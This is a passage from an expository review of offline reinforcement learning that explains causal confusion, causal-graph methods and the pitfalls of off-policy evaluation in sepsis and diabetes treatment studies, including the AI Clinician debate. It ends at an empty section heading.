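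The second task was a maze in which the goal was in the top-right corner in 6,000 recorded episodes and at a random place in 200. Learners trained with uniform sampling became good at finding the top-right corner, even in hard mazes, but they also went there when the goal was elsewhere. Learners trained with active sampling reached the uniform learners' best score in half as many training steps, though both groups ended with similar scores.

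For the third task, the researchers printed the previous action on the screen of Atari games, as de Haan and colleagues had done. Only a few of the twenty games they tried showed causal confusion, so they chose Enduro, a car-racing game that showed it consistently. Active sampling reached a score about 40% higher than uniform sampling did. The gap remained when both had less data:

| Share of the log used | Uniform sampling | Sampling by disagreement | Sampling by prediction error |
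|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 470 | 780 | 560 |
| 70% | 570 | 850 | 820 |
| 90% | 660 | 1,000 | 980 |

Training on half of the log with disagreement-based sampling worked better than training on 90% of it with uniform sampling. Collecting more records with the same skewed mix would therefore be a slow way to fix the problem. Disagreement among ten networks identified useful records better than disagreement among three, and a group of three learned faster when the group of ten chose its records.

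Two features of the experiments make the method look better than it is. The researchers ran the policies in the environment after each round of training and used the scores to decide when a method had converged. They also knew what the misleading feature was, so they could build test cases around it. In the maze, scores on an evaluation with the same mix of goals as the log would have levelled off after 10,000 to 20,000 steps, and a developer who stopped there would have deployed a policy that still relied on the misleading feature.

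Active sampling cannot help when the correlation is perfect. If every recorded stop had a yellow tile and every recorded move had a grey one, "obey the tile" and "obey the light" would fit all the records equally well, and drawing some records more often would not change that. For this case, Gupta and colleagues point to a method by Lee, Yao and Finn that trains a varied set of policies, each consistent with the records, and chooses among them with validation data. The validation data must include a newly collected case in which the tile and light disagree.

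### A robot and the colour of the background

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes an experiment in which a correlation in the training data harmed a physical robot's performance, and how the problem was repaired. Agia trained a robot arm to take a particular book from a shelf. The arm could pull the book out horizontally if it was free, but had to pull vertically if another book lay on top, so that the upper book would not fall. The demonstrations contained equal numbers of both movements, but horizontal pulls happened more often in front of a white background and vertical pulls in front of another colour.

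The tests all used the white background, with small changes in the number and position of the other books. The first policy succeeded in 11 of 25 trials (44%). It often pulled horizontally even when a book was stacked on top. The camera image contained the information needed to choose correctly, but the policy's choice of movement had come to depend partly on the background colour.

Agia's method, CUPID, estimates how the policy's success would change if training gave a particular demonstration slightly more weight. It first runs the policy, here 25 times, and calculates which demonstrations made each action more likely. This counts in favour of a demonstration if the run succeeded and against it if the run failed. The method identified horizontal pulls in front of a white background as the main source of failures, and its selection left a more balanced set of demonstrations. A policy trained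 on that set succeeded in 21 of 25 trials (84%). The difference is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be luck.

Two competing methods did not find the cause. One trained a classifier to distinguish states in successful runs from those in failed runs. The classifier identified the stacked book as the cause, but the book was present when the policy failed and did not cause the failure. The other method used only the demonstrations and favoured consistent, predictable movements. It kept too many horizontal pulls, because they varied less than vertical ones, and barely improved performance.

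CUPID's advantage came from the trial runs, so the experiment does not show that a fixed log is enough. Twenty-five failures with books do little harm, but a hospital could not let a policy that had learned spurious correlations treat 25 patients to find out which records caused its errors. The robot also learned by imitation, so the experiment does not test value estimates.

### Learning which variables affect which

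Another approach is to work out which variables affect which others, then predict each variable using only those that affect it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Causal Structured World Models* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) does this with a program called FOCUS, which learns a model of the environment that predicts each variable's next value and uses statistical tests to choose the inputs for each prediction.

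A small example shows what can go wrong without such a choice. Suppose a car's deceleration equals the pressure on the brake pedal, and in the log the wiper setting always matches the pedal because drivers brake in heavy rain. With both on the same scale, the formula

$$\text{deceleration} = (1-\lambda)\times\text{brake} + \lambda\times\text{wipers}$$

fits every record exactly, whatever the value of $\lambda$. Training methods usually prefer small weights, and the smallest pair is one half each. The resulting model predicts that wipers alone slow the car half as much as full braking, and that braking on a dry day works half as well as it does.

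FOCUS uses an independence test to check whether each current variable still helps predict each next-step variable once the other current variables are known. If it doesn't, FOCUS removes it as an input for that prediction. Each remaining link runs from the current variable to the next-step variable, since the future cannot cause the past.

The test has to hold common causes fixed, such as rain, which may both slow the traffic and make drivers switch on the wipers. But holding a common *effect* fixed creates false links. Suppose an alarm sounds if the engine was hot or the car is now fast. When it sounds, slow cars mostly had hot engines, although heat has no effect on speed. FOCUS therefore holds fixed the other variables at the current step and none at the next step.

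In a simulated car with six state variables and one action, FOCUS classified 99.3% of the links correctly from one million records. Its accuracy fell to 65% when it held every other variable fixed, including those at the next step, and to 62% when it used a test that detects only linear relations. LNCM, a method designed for learning by trial and error, reached 52% from ten million records, which is close to guessing.

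Zhu and colleagues also prove a bound on the error in a policy's estimated value. The part due to spurious inputs is

$$\frac{\gamma\,R_{\max}\,S_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)^2}\,(1+g)\,\lambda_{\max}\,n_s(n_s+n_a)\,\rho$$

Here $n_s$ and $n_a$ are the numbers of state and action variables, $R_{\max}$ and $S_{\max}$ are the largest reward and state value, and $g$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ measure how closely the spurious inputs track the real ones. The last factor, $\rho$, is the number of spurious links in the model divided by the number of possible links. With ten state variables and two action variables, there are 120 possible links. If 30 are real and the model uses all 120, $\rho$ is 0.75. With the correct graph, $\rho$ is zero, so the term is zero.

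The bound explains a tendency but is too loose to certify a policy. Another of its terms grows with the difference between the learned policy and the behaviour policy. At a discount factor of 0.99, that term alone exceeds the largest possible total reward unless the two policies are almost identical. The proof also covers only linear models and assumes the true graph is known, while in practice FOCUS has to estimate it.

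FOCUS learns policies by passing its model to MOPO, an existing pessimistic method that learns a model of the environment. The table compares FOCUS with MOPO alone and with LNCM's graph. "Random" logs come from random actions, "single-policy" logs from one mediocre policy, and "mixed" logs from everything recorded while training that policy.

| Log | FOCUS | MOPO, no graph | LNCM |
|---|---|---|---|
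| Car, random | 68.1 | −30.3 | 9.9 |
| Car, single-policy | −58.9 | −50.1 | −5.4 |
| Car, mixed | 86.2 | 46.2 | 11.4 |
| Pendulum, random | 23.5 | 8.5 | 13.3 |
| Pendulum, single-policy | 24.9 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Pendulum, mixed | 49.2 | 43.4 | 16.3 |

FOCUS had the highest score on five of the six logs, although scores on the car logs varied widely between runs. Its advantage on the pendulum was smallest with the mixed log, where varied behaviour had already weakened the false correlations. All three methods failed on the single-policy car log. For instance, if a car always travels at the same speed, its sideways speed nearly determines its forward speed, so the log has little data that could separate their effects.

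*BECAUSE* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2024) combines a learned graph with pessimism. It represents the state and action as one list of features and the next state as another. A matrix connects the two lists, and a zero in the matrix means that a feature in the first list has no effect on a feature in the second. The method alternates between estimating the features and testing which entries should be zero. When it plans, it subtracts an uncertainty score from each action's reward.

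The method assumes *invariance*, meaning that the pattern of which features affect which stays the same between the log and deployment, though the strengths of those effects may change. If wipers have no effect on grip in the mountains, they must have none on the coast.

Lin and colleagues built 18 tasks from three simulated settings, with logs from random, medium and expert behaviour, to test a method that combines a learned graph with pessimism. Half of the tasks changed something at test time. In one, a robot had to lift a cube whose colour was correlated with its position in the log but not in the test. The method's average success rate was 73.3% when the test matched the log and 43.0% when it did not. Without the learned graph, the rates fell to 57.9% and 33.2%, and without pessimism, to 64.4% and 32.4%.

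### Training against broken correlations

A learner can also be trained on artificially created combinations of features that its environment rarely produces. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi et al., 2023) starts with the example of a self-driving car that sees heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night. Brightness and traffic both depend on human activity, which the car does not observe, and neither causes the other. Unlike the hidden confounder that distorts the braking log, human activity here links two parts of the state and does not affect the choice of action. A policy that has learned to expect empty roads in the dark may fail when a big concert brings heavy traffic at night.

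Their program takes a recorded state and replaces one of its variables with the value from another record. It picks the record that differs most in that variable and least in all the others. The altered state might be, for example, a busy street at night. A learned model then predicts what would happen next, and the policy trains on a mixture of real and altered records. The model includes a graph of which variables affect which, and a penalty keeps the number of links small.

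The experiments covered eight driving and robot-arm tasks, with scores scaled so that an ordinary learner gets 1 in its training environment. When the correlation changed, the ordinary learner's average fell to 0.40, while the new program averaged 0.91. In the unchanged environment, the new program averaged 0.98, close to the ordinary learner's score. Two learners trained to withstand random noise averaged 0.31 and 0.32 after the change, worse than the ordinary learner. Training on small disturbances in all directions did not prepare a policy for a large, specific change such as a busy street at night.

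Gupta and colleagues tested the idea of sampling uncertain records more often. A learner that did this averaged only 0.38, probably because the training environments contained few exceptions to sample.

The experiments also show that dropping inputs is only a partial remedy. Penalizing the ordinary learner for using many inputs helped when the misleading feature was irrelevant to the task, as brightness is to driving, but not when both features mattered, as with the positions of a door and its handle. In that case the policy needs both inputs and has to handle combinations that are rare in its training data.

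Swapping values sometimes breaks a real connection between variables and produces states that could not occur. The program did well when it altered between 20% and 70% of its records, but beyond 80% it did badly both before and after the change. It also learned by acting in the environment, which let it correct its model. An offline version would have to rely on the model's predictions for combinations with no records.

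### How much structure records can reveal

Graph-based methods assume that the causal graph can be inferred from the logged data. De Haan and colleagues call this impossible in general without experiments. FOCUS succeeded only because its log included all the relevant variables and the logged behaviour varied enough to separate their effects.

*Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (Volodin, Wichers and Nixon, 2020) tested this in a simulated world where a character loses health at every step and regains it by eating food. The character can also collect keys, which open chests. In one layout the key lies on the way to the food, and in another the two are close together, so the character usually has a key when it eats. The food display sometimes shows food where there is none. Under these conditions, the learned causal graph included a false link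 from keys to health.

Records of ordinary behaviour led to the correct graph when the layout was random, but almost never in the two layouts that tied keys to food. In the layout with the key and food close together, no run found the correct graph without deliberate experiments. The researchers rewarded the character for making the current graph's predictions fail, and it learned to open a chest, which used up the key, and to eat afterwards. Records of this behaviour broke the false link, and more rounds of such experiments usually shortened the search.

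The noisy display matters because it can make a model prefer a false cause to the real one. Suppose the real cause predicts the outcome with a 5% error rate because its sensor is unreliable, while an accompanying feature is wrong in 2% of the records. A model that can use only one of them makes fewer errors with the accompanying feature, and more records of the same sort make that choice more certain. The choice would reverse if training drew the records in that 2% at least 2.6 times as often as the others. But a sampler that favours records with large errors would also draw the ones in which the sensor failed, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that this sort of noise needs further study.

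Volodin and colleagues define the right graph $G$ as the one with the smallest error $L_\pi(G)$ under the least favourable policy:

$$G^* = \arg\min_G \max_\pi L_\pi(G)$$

A learner can use a log to calculate the error only for the policies that produced it. A feature that accompanies success without causing it predicts well under those policies. Its weakness appears only under an untried policy, and a learned policy can be one.

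The amount of data required is another obstacle. FOCUS needed a million records for a car with 42 possible links. A single pump wearer would take 19 years to produce that many at one reading every ten minutes. A hospital model with 50 variables and two actions has 2,600 possible links, so even 99.3% accuracy would leave about 18 of them wrong.

Removing a real link from the graph can do more harm than keeping a false one. A false link leaves the model no worse than one without a graph, at least for that variable. But if a test wrongly removed ice from the inputs that predict crashes, the model would go back to the drivers' totals of 5.8% for light braking and 18.1% for hard braking. Ice would change from a recorded cause into a hidden confounder, and light braking, the more dangerous action, would look safer.

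When data are scarce, independence tests tend towards the more harmful error of missing a real link, because their default result is no link until the records show one. A small log would fail to show a rare side effect of a drug, for example. Perfect correlation is worse. If drivers had braked hard on every icy road and lightly on every dry one, ice would add no information once braking was known, and vice versa, so a test could remove both.

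A poor graph can be worse than none. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, a variant that estimated its graph once from the whole log and did not refine it had success rates of 39.3% and 25.2%, well below the 57.9% and 33.2% of the variant with no graph. LNCM, whose graph was little better than guesswork, scored far below MOPO on both mixed logs. An offline user who has only the log has no direct way to tell whether their graph is poor.

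### Reward models learned from preferences

In all these examples, the rewards in the log were correct. Often nobody has recorded a reward, and developers learn one from people's choices between pairs of recorded behaviours. A common form of *reward model* assumes that the probability of preferring behaviour $A$ to behaviour $B$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,r(B)-r(A)}}$$

and fits the reward function $r$ to the recorded choices. Causal confusion can enter here as well, since a feature that accompanies the preferred behaviour may receive credit for it.

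*Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, reports that Tien and four colleagues studied this in 2022 and found confusion about the true reward in three robot tasks, even with large numbers of comparisons. They also examined how the type of data, the capacity of the reward model and the method of generating preferences affected this confusion. Gupta and colleagues describe a case from this work in which a robot feeds a person. Every preferred recording includes some force towards the mouth, because the spoon has to get there, so a reward model can easily learn that more force is better.

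This kind of error is dangerous because a policy trained on the learned reward learns to produce whatever the reward model scores too highly. A driving policy that has learned the wrong role for the wipers fails only when the weather changes, but a feeding robot that maximises force creates the harmful situation itself, even in ordinary conditions.

The same ambiguity arises in reward models for chatbots. Suppose that in every logged pair, people preferred an answer that was both correct and 100 words longer than the other. The log determines only the total credit for correctness and an extra 100 words, just as the driving log determined only the total for brake and wipers. If the model splits the credit evenly, it gives a wrong answer a higher reward than a correct one that is 200 words shorter. More pairs of the same kind would not determine the split, but a few comparisons between short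 correct answers and long wrong ones would begin to do so.

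## Medical records, and why testing on the same records can miss the fault

A hospital needs to evaluate a treatment policy before using it on patients, but it usually has only the log that trained the policy or records of other patients from the same wards. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare, published between 2016 and 2026. Three tested their policies in a prospective human trial, and two used a simulator. The other 45 relied entirely on past records, so their results are only as reliable as their off-policy evaluation.

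### Two ways to score a policy from past records

*Importance sampling* gives more weight to patients whose recorded treatment resembles what the new policy would have chosen. It has four steps:

1. Estimate from the log the probability $\pi_\beta(a \mid s)$ that clinicians choose each treatment in each state.
2. For every decision in a patient's record, divide the new policy's probability of the recorded treatment by the clinicians' probability.
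3. Multiply these ratios together to get the patient's weight, $w_i$.
4. Average the patients' total rewards, $G_i$, using the weights.

$$w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad \hat V = \frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

This is the *weighted* form, which divides by the sum of the weights. The original form divides by the number of patients and varies more from sample to sample.

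Suppose the new policy always gives treatment A and then treatment B, and that clinicians chose A 50% of the time and B 25% of the time. A patient who received A and then B has a weight of 2 × 4 = 8 and counts as eight patients. Every other patient has a weight of zero.

Most patients therefore drop out of the estimate when there are many decisions. The *effective sample size*, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, measures how many equally weighted patients would give a similarly reliable estimate. Ten patients, one with a weight of 91 and nine with a weight of 1, count as about 1.2. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) reports that a cohort of 3,855 patients had an effective sample size of a few dozen when used to evaluate a sepsis policy. Modest disagreement can cause such a loss. If each record has 18 decisions and clinicians agree with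 the policy on 77% of them, only about 35 of the 3,855 patients match it throughout.

*Fitted Q-evaluation* avoids matching whole histories. It estimates the value function of the new policy directly:

1. Start with a guess for $Q$, such as zero everywhere.
2. For each recorded decision, compute a target, $r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\,Q(s',a')$. This is the recorded reward plus the discounted value of what the new policy would do in the recorded next state.
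3. Fit $Q$ to the targets, usually with a neural network.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, then average $Q$ over the patients' first states, using the new policy's first treatment.

This copes better with long records, but where clinicians rarely did what the new policy would do, the network has to guess.

Faults in the log carry over into both methods' estimates. For example, the drivers' log omits ice, and both methods use it to estimate a crash rate of 5.8% for the policy of always braking lightly, when the true rate is 21%. Importance sampling gives each of the 5,000 light-braking records a weight of 2 and the others zero, which yields 290 × 2 crashes in 10,000. It goes wrong in step 1, because the probability of light braking should depend on the ice. Fitted Q-evaluation fits the average outcome of the light-braking records and goes wrong in step 3, because it averages over the wrong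 mix of roads.

Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, describe a language model that proposes sepsis treatments and a critic that chooses among them. On patients held out from training, a *doubly robust* estimate put the system's value 0.214 above the clinicians' (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300), and fitted Q-evaluation agreed. A doubly robust estimate starts from a fitted $Q$ and corrects it with the weighted average of its errors on the records. It is accurate if either the fitted values or the weights are right, but a hidden confounder can make both wrong, so its agreement with fitted Q-evaluation is weak evidence that either method is right. In the braking log, the fitted value's errors average zero, so the correction is zero and the estimate stays at 5.8%.

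### The AI Clinician and its critics

Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and *vasopressors*, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, but they disagree about the doses. In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented a policy learned from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They divided each patient's record into four-hour blocks, sorted the blocks into 750 states, and combined five levels of each treatment into 25 actions. They estimated how often each action led from one state to another from the records. They then computed the policy with the highest expected reward, which was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

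They estimated with weighted importance sampling that the policy's value was reliably higher than the clinicians'. In a separate set of hospitals, mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the policy's recommendations.

That second result could arise even if the dose had no effect on survival. Suppose a unit has 50 mild patients, of whom 10% die, and 50 severe patients, of whom 40% die, whatever the dose. If clinicians happen to give the recommended dose to 60% of the mild patients and 20% of the severe ones, then 7 of the 40 patients who got the recommended dose die (17.5%), compared with 18 of the other 60 (30%).

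Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, found a warning sign in the original paper. The original researchers had repeated their analysis 500 times and included a policy of giving no drugs. In most repetitions, this "zero-drug" policy scored higher than the clinicians, though few doctors would believe that septic patients do better without treatment.

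Jeter and colleagues then rebuilt the method using one-hour blocks and 5,366 MIMIC-III patients, all of whom had received both treatments. Their best policy had an estimated value of 40, equivalent to a mortality of about 30%, in a group where 40% actually died. But it advised no treatment for one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours.

They attributed the problem to the evaluation as well as the learning. When a policy would have treated a patient differently from the clinicians, importance sampling gives that patient almost no weight, whether the different treatment would have helped or harmed. If the policy differs mostly in the hardest cases, those cases barely count toward its score but still count toward the clinicians' score.

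In principle the weights correct for this, but only on average. Suppose clinicians in the same unit give the policy's treatment to every mild patient and to about one severe patient in a hundred. Each severe patient who gets that treatment then has a weight of 100. In about 60% of such units, none of the 50 severe patients gets it, and the estimated mortality is about 10% when the truth is 25%. If exactly one does, the estimate is about 70% if that patient dies and 3% if the patient survives.

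Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the zero-drug score is misleading because the estimator keeps only the patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest. They denied that the same bias explains their own policy's score, because a policy that benefited from this bias would mostly recommend no treatment, while theirs gives more vasopressor and less fluid than clinicians did. They also pointed out that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model on a fraction of the data, and had shown one unusual patient, whose clinicians had also tolerated a very low blood pressure for more than ten hours.

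The criticism of the replication is fair, since one patient provides little evidence about a policy. The argument about the zero-drug score is weaker. It shows that the policy did not simply learn to withhold drugs, but a policy that recommends drugs can still have an inflated score if the patients who match it are unusually healthy.

Komorowski and colleagues also defended their model of the patients by using it to simulate 2.5 million patient histories under the clinicians' policy. It predicted a mortality of 22.47%, against 22.5% in the records. This check can't detect confounding. A model fitted to the drivers' log would predict crash rates of 5.8% for light braking and 18.1% for hard braking. It would predict 11.95% for the drivers' even mixture of the two, exactly the recorded rate, but would be wrong about every other policy.

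They limited what the policy could do wrong by excluding treatments that clinicians rarely gave. In 513 of the 750 states, clinicians had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time. They also stressed that the system was a proof of concept, "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients.

The two sides also disagreed about rewards. Jeter and colleagues wanted a reward for keeping blood pressure healthy, so that the learner could connect vasopressors with their immediate effect. Komorowski and colleagues answered that treatments that improve such short-term measures have sometimes worsened survival in trials. Gottesman and colleagues, who include three of the AI Clinician's developers, similarly warn in their guidelines that a policy rewarded only for blood pressure may cause long-term harm by giving too much vasopressor.

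Gottesman and colleagues advise readers of such studies to ask whether the learner had every variable that influenced the clinicians' decisions, how large the effective sample was, and whether the policy would behave as intended in future. They conclude that records are more reliable for refining existing treatments than for discovering new ones, because the effective sample is larger for policies close to current practice.

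### Sicker patients get more treatment

Severely ill patients tend to receive more treatment and also die more often. A learner trained on records that don't show how ill they are will therefore underestimate the benefit of treatment. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues found this bias in policies trained on 21,189 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III (*Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, 2021).

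The way researchers define the states can cause the fault even if the log contains the relevant measurements. Standard clustering can put patients in septic shock, who have dangerously low blood pressure, in the same state as patients who are not in shock. Within that state, the untreated patients are mostly the healthier ones, so withholding treatment looks good. The same thing would happen if the drivers' log recorded ice but an analyst grouped icy and dry roads together.

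Liu and colleagues looked for states in which clinicians gave very different vasopressor doses to patients with and without shock. Such a difference suggests that the clinicians were using information that the state leaves out. The researchers then weighted the measurements so that the clusters defining the states followed outcomes and treatments more closely, and the difference in doses within states became much smaller. This weighting can't correct for information that was never recorded.

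After the repair, their policy still rejected 69.9% of the clinicians' recorded treatments as inferior, with 99% confidence. The confidence level comes from resampling the same records, so it accounts for chance but not for confounding, which remains however many such records are added. Liu and colleagues also estimated policy values from their model of the patients, without importance weights, and found no significant difference between the clinicians' policy and one that gave no vasopressor and the least fluid. Importance sampling therefore can't be the whole reason for the zero-drug policy's odd results, though the reply to Jeter and colleagues might suggest it is.

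Pessimism does not remove this bias either. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (2026) uses conservative Q-learning, a pessimistic method, and acknowledges that it cannot remove bias from how clinicians selected patients for treatment. The paper presents its policy as a source of hypotheses.

### Counting hazardous decisions

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), including three of the AI Clinician's developers, later tested its safety without relying on estimated outcomes. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, they asked clinical experts to define four hazardous decisions, then counted how often the clinicians and the policy chose them at 984,269 decision points in MIMIC-III.

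| Hazardous decision | Decision points where it could arise | Share where clinicians chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no fluid and no vasopressor, despite low blood pressure | 29,089 | 54% |
| Maximum vasopressor dose, despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 3% |
| No fluid, despite low blood pressure and signs of too little blood volume | 661 | 54% |
| Maximum fluid dose, despite normal blood pressure and signs of fluid overload | 9,409 | 37% |

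The clinicians made 21,489 hazardous decisions, and the policy recommended 20,079. The policy did better than the clinicians on three of the hazards, and on the third hazard in the table the difference could have been due to chance. The researchers then retrained the policy with a 30-point penalty, chosen by trial and error, for each hazardous decision in the records. The retrained policy recommended 18,929 hazardous decisions, about 12% fewer than the clinicians made.

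A count like this needs only the recorded state and the policy's recommendation, so confounding between treatment and survival can't distort it directly. But it covers only the states that patients reached under the clinicians' care. If the policy's early doses would push more patients into low blood pressure, the count would not include the extra chances for error.

The hazard labels also depend on what the log contains. Some clinicians probably had good reasons for a "hazardous" decision. For example, they may deliberately keep blood pressure high after certain brain haemorrhages, or leave low blood pressure untreated in a dying patient. Festor and colleagues tried to exclude patients at the end of life but acknowledge that some remained. Clinicians also tended to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise fairly well. Penalising all such decisions could teach the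 policy to overtreat these patients.

The researchers also used off-policy evaluation to check whether the penalty had lowered the policy's value. The estimates were 0 for the clinicians, 99.5 for the original policy and 90 for the retrained one. If survival still earned +100 and death −100, as in the 2018 study, 99.5 would mean that 399 patients in 400 survive, and 0 would mean that half of the clinicians' patients died. Neither is plausible when 22.5% of the patients in the records died. The estimates are therefore poor evidence that the safer policy loses little performance, but the counts of hazardous decisions don't depend on them.

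### Earlier vasopressin and lower mortality

Doctors usually start with the vasopressor norepinephrine and may add a second, vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on the records of 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin. They tested it on the records of 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

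The policy would have given vasopressin to 87% of these patients, while clinicians gave it to 31%. It would also have started vasopressin earlier and while patients were on lower doses of norepinephrine. Weighted importance sampling favoured the policy. After adjusting for recorded differences between patients, the researchers also found that the odds of death in hospital were 19% lower for hours in which the clinicians' decision matched the policy's than for hours in which it did not (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

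This is a better test than the 2018 comparison of doses because it adjusts for recorded severity. The toy unit where doses do nothing would pass it if severity were in the records. But the log omitted the source of the infection and when doctors brought it under control, and both could affect survival and the choice of treatment.

The researchers calculated how strong an omitted factor would have to be to explain the result. Their *E-value* of 1.46 means that the factor would need a risk ratio of about 1.46 with both following the policy and dying. People who know the wards have to judge whether such a factor is likely, as they do with the value of Γ at which a conclusion fails. A ratio of 1.46 is not very large, and a single factor such as delayed surgery for an infected abdomen could plausibly reach it.

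They also ran tests in which a sound analysis should find nothing. In one, they checked whether following the policy predicted death in an odd-numbered hour rather than an even-numbered one. The odds ratio was 1.17 (0.94 to 1.44), consistent with no effect. But it is nearly as far from 1 as the main result is in the other direction, and the interval is wide enough that the test could miss a moderate bias.

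Other choices changed the result more. The reduction in mortality was no longer statistically significant with two-hour blocks instead of one-hour blocks, or when every part of the reward had equal weight. *ABC'S of AI*, a 2026 guide to help clinicians interpret such studies, questions the original reward, which gave −20 for a death and +1 for a decrease in the norepinephrine dose. Without discounting, twenty decreases would cancel out a death. The guide warns that such small rewards can accumulate and influence the policy too much.

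Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge that confounding may have obscured the true effects and call for randomised trials before anyone uses the policy at the bedside.

### What time blocks do to the test

Block length matters because grouping records can create effects that never happened. In the hospital records that Frost and colleagues studied, even one-hour blocks reversed the order of most paired glucose readings and insulin changes, and longer blocks reversed a larger proportion.

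Researchers have to decide which observations to pair with each block's treatment, and both common choices have a fault. If they use observations from the same block, some come after the treatment and may reflect its effect. Jeter and colleagues describe a patient whose blood pressure plummets, who receives a vasopressor and who recovers, all within one four-hour block. The block may show normal blood pressure and a vasopressor, so an algorithm could learn to give the drug to patients with normal pressure. If researchers use observations from the previous block, as the recommended procedure does, the drop in blood pressure seems to come after the treatment.

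Averaging can also hide the harm that a safety constraint is meant to limit. Suppose a pump wearer's glucose is 60 mg/dL for 40 minutes and 120 mg/dL for the rest of a four-hour block. If every ten minutes below 70 mg/dL has a cost of 1, the true cost is 4. But the block average is 110 mg/dL, so the cost in the grouped log is zero. Frost and colleagues found that averaging masked many episodes of both low and high glucose in the hospital records.

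To test the effect on evaluation, the researchers needed to know how policies really perform, so they used 30 virtual patients from the diabetes simulator, with 18 for training, 6 for choosing when to stop training and 6 for the final test. A competent but imperfect program treated the training patients, adjusting insulin at random intervals of ten minutes to two hours and producing 10 million records. The researchers kept one copy of the records unaltered, split one into ten-minute decisions and grouped others into two-hour or four-hour blocks. They then trained policies on each copy with three methods, 50 times each, and ran them on the test patients.

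None of the policies trained on grouped records beat the program that produced the log. Yet fitted Q-evaluation on the grouped records predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. Its predictions were reasonably accurate on the unaltered records and on those split into ten-minute decisions.

The same distortion affected both the policy and its test. Suppose grouping makes a certain insulin change appear to be followed by good glucose levels. The learner picks that change, and fitted Q-evaluation, working from the same table, predicts the same good levels. Making predictions for six unseen patients did not expose the problem, because the value estimates still came from the grouped records. Holding back some patients guards against chance results but not against a fault that every record shares.

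Frost and colleagues recommend keeping decisions at the times they were actually made. Their calculation uses each decision's real duration and discounts the value of the next state by $\gamma^{\Delta t}$, where $\Delta t$ is that duration in time steps. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, a two-hour decision of twelve steps gives a factor of 0.89. Researchers could have used this method for years, but 43 of the 50 studies in the review used resampled records, and only one modelled irregular decision times.

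The simulator in this experiment timed decisions at random, whereas a worried nurse acts sooner, so the timing in its records carried no sign of such worry. The program that produced the log also chose doses from the same kinds of readings that the log contains. The accuracy of fitted Q-evaluation on the unaltered records is therefore encouraging for logs without hidden confounders, but it does not show that the method would be accurate on hospital logs.

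Shorter blocks may help where researchers can't avoid blocks. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, by Sun and Tang, compared blocks of one, two, four and eight hours. The one-hour and two-hour blocks gave the best and most stable policies overall, although the pattern varied with the training set-up. But because the patients were real, the researchers could compare the policies only by off-policy evaluation, whose accuracy depends on the blocks.

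### Checking whether the patients are comparable

Statisticians who use patient records to compare treatments routinely check for *covariate balance*, but studies of offline reinforcement learning mostly omit this check. If the importance weights are right, then after weighting, patients who received different treatments should be similar in age, blood pressure and other recorded measurements. If they are not, the estimated probabilities of treatment are wrong, perhaps because the model is poor or because clinicians used information missing from the log.

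Spear, Pope and Sebire, in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, applied the check to the standard sepsis data, with 25 treatments and up to 18 four-hour blocks. On patients held out from training, weighting made the groups more alike for the first two decisions but less alike after that. The weighted groups did not meet the usual threshold for acceptable balance, a standardised difference of 0.25. With only the five levels of fluid as treatments, weighting helped for the first four decisions.

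There are too many possible treatment sequences for the number of patients. Three decisions with 25 options each make 15,625 sequences, and Liu and colleagues counted about 21,000 intensive-care stays for sepsis in the whole database. Few patients share any one sequence, and a few large weights dominate each group.

Analysts have two standard remedies for large weights. *Clipping* sets a maximum weight, and the *Hajek* method divides by the sum of the weights, as weighted importance sampling does. With either one, the weighted groups appeared more alike than the unweighted groups throughout the record. Spear and colleagues show that this is misleading. Suppose clinicians had a 30% chance of choosing each recorded treatment, and the maximum weight is 100. By the fourth decision, the correct weight is 123, so clipping reduces it to 100. Later, nearly every patient has a weight of 100, which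 is the same as not weighting. The check then compares the unweighted groups with themselves, so it shows no deterioration. The Hajek method fails in a similar way when very few patients share a sequence.

The AI Clinician and the vasopressin study both used weighted importance sampling, which can make an estimate look stable and also hide the reason not to trust it. This does not prove that their estimates are wrong. Spear and colleagues conclude that such studies either have a high risk of bias or can't be assessed with existing checks, and that either way nobody can conclude they are statistically robust.

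Passing the check would not be conclusive either, because it covers only recorded measurements. Suppose the drivers' log also contained the hour of the day, which had no connection with braking or ice. Weighting every record by 2 would balance the hour perfectly, but light braking would still look about three times safer.

### Evidence from outside the log

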